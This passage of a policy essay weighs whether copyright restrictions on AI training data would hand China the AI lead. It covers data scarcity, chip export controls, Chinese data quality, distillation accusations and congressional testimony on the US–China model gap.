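The best case for the third premise, that a gap in data would settle the contest, begins with scarcity. Developers need data as well as talent and computing power, and Hwang and Levine cite a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that developers will have used up the world's public human text between 2026 and 2032. As text runs short, a rule that denies one side a large part of it does more damage. Some plaintiffs in the copyright lawsuits also want courts to order the destruction of existing models, and the potential damages could bankrupt a developer. An American industry that lost its models and its money would be unable to compete, even if it had more chips.

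Just Security's *AI Copyright Wars Threaten U.S. Technological Primacy* also warns rightsholders that if Chinese models learn from more material and win the world market, China's looser copyright practices will become the global norm and leave authors everywhere worse off. This argument holds only if access to copyrighted material determines who wins the market. And if the United States permitted unlicensed training to prevent that outcome, it would establish the same norm itself.

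Evidence on other inputs to AI makes it doubtful that copyright is decisive. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem (2026)* finds that the controls made Chinese AI development more expensive and less certain. Lee and Liu (2026), in *Navigating Turbulence*, compare the two countries' legal systems and conclude that China may have some advantage in access to training data, while the United States keeps superior resources by controlling exports. If they are right, the United States has led while China had an advantage in data.

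China's data may also be less useful than its volume suggests. Experts cited in *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) said China has more data than anywhere else, but it is "not very diverse" and of relatively low quality because the country's systems are inward-looking. They mostly meant data from apps and services, which matters less for a language model than books and articles do.

Not everyone thinks chips are decisive either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation, and argues that better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. That weakens the case for chips, but it doesn't strengthen the case for data. If clever engineering can make up for a shortage of chips, it can probably make up for some shortage of text as well.

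Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in April 2026 that Chinese models were about half a year behind the leading American ones, and that the two countries had different goals (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). American companies put having the most capable system above almost everything else, while Chinese companies want wide use and give away models that are good enough for many purposes. American firms have already lost the lead among models that anyone can download. Licence fees would make American services more expensive where free Chinese ones already undercut them. That is a fair point for OpenAI's side, although free models will undercut paid ones regardless of copyright law.

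Lohn also described distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of somebody else's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company have accused Chinese developers of doing this to them. If the accusations are true, Chinese developers get some of the benefit of American training data without collecting it, and anything that held back American models would slow them too. Looser copyright rules would then help both countries. Lohn told the commission that if Congress grants AI companies relief, including from copyright, "the benefits should not accrue to China", and that developers should first prove that they can protect their technology. OpenAI's submission attached no such condition to its copyright requests.

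The third premise remains unproven because no one has measured how much worse a leading model becomes when its developer has to license or leave out copyrighted work. The half-year gap can't settle the question, since developers in both countries have trained on vast amounts of copyrighted text. A country with most of the computing power seems able to withstand a modest loss of data, but it might not withstand a near-total one.

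That difference could undermine Turkewitz's position. Rules that make developers pay for books, or stop them using pirated ones, would probably not give China the lead. But his own rule is stricter and leaves no collective or compulsory licences to fall back on, so it would bring American developers closer to a near-total loss.
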